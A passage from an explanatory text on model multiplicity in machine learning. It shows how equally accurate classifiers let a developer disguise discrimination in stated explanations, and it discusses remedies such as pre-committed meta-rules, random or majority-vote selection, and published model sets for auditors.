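A developer can also use the freedom to hide an objectionable practice. Black and colleagues cite work on two credit models that made identical predictions, one explained by gender and the other by income and tax payments. Correlated concepts make such a substitution easy. Suppose a CV classifier gives a weight of −0.6 to both "mentions childcare" and "gap in employment", which have a correlation of 0.95. Moving all the weight to the employment gap would raise the log-loss by only 0.0036, assuming standardised scores and h = 0.2 as before. Parents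 would face nearly the same rejections, but the explanation would no longer include childcare.

The two papers differ more over what must accompany the choice of a classifier than over the facts. Rudin and colleagues emphasise what users can gain by searching the set of equally accurate classifiers. Black and colleagues ask what the developer owes to people who have no part in that search. Their concern applies especially to concept-based explanations, because a developer can change the stated reasons while leaving almost every decision the same.

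### Setting the rules before choosing

Black and colleagues propose that developers write down and justify the requirements a model has to meet. They call this a *meta-rule*. In their example, a loan model must have accuracy above 95%, use only features from recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies.

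A meta-rule should specify the desired outcome directly. For the CV classifier, banning the childcare concept would achieve little, because other concepts could take its place. A limit on the gap in rejection rates between equally qualified parents and other applicants would exclude classifiers that disadvantage parents through those other concepts. Fixing the rule before anyone sees the classifiers' weights also makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards for preferring one of them.

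Several models may still meet every requirement. Black and colleagues suggest three ways to handle this, each suited to different circumstances:

- **Majority vote:** All the models vote on each case. This suits a government agency that has to treat people consistently.
- **A random model for each case:** This suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show.
- **One random model for all cases:** This suits separate lenders or employers, because if they all used the same majority vote, one rejection could mean rejection everywhere.

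Choosing a classifier at random means deliberately leaving the choice to chance, while choosing arbitrarily means picking one without considering the alternatives. A random choice can be fair, but it provides no evidence that the selected model's concepts drive the label.

Combining the models does not settle the choice either. Fisher and colleagues point out that many different combinations may fit equally well, so the same ambiguity arises in choosing a combination. D'Amour compares averaging to combining contradictory causal models that all fit the data, and says that combining such models rarely gives the right answer. In his study, averages sometimes did better on stress tests, but where the models varied a lot, an average could do worse than the best individual model. He recommends more precise requirements, better use of domain knowledge and better data collection.

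If developers published the whole set of good classifiers along with the one they selected, an outsider could check how unusual the selected classifier's explanation is. In the CV example, the set would include classifiers that gave weight to childcare. But developers can only publish the classifiers they found, and a narrow search might miss the most revealing alternatives. Black and colleagues therefore want developers to record what limited their search, including money, staff and data, so that an auditor can judge whether they looked hard enough.
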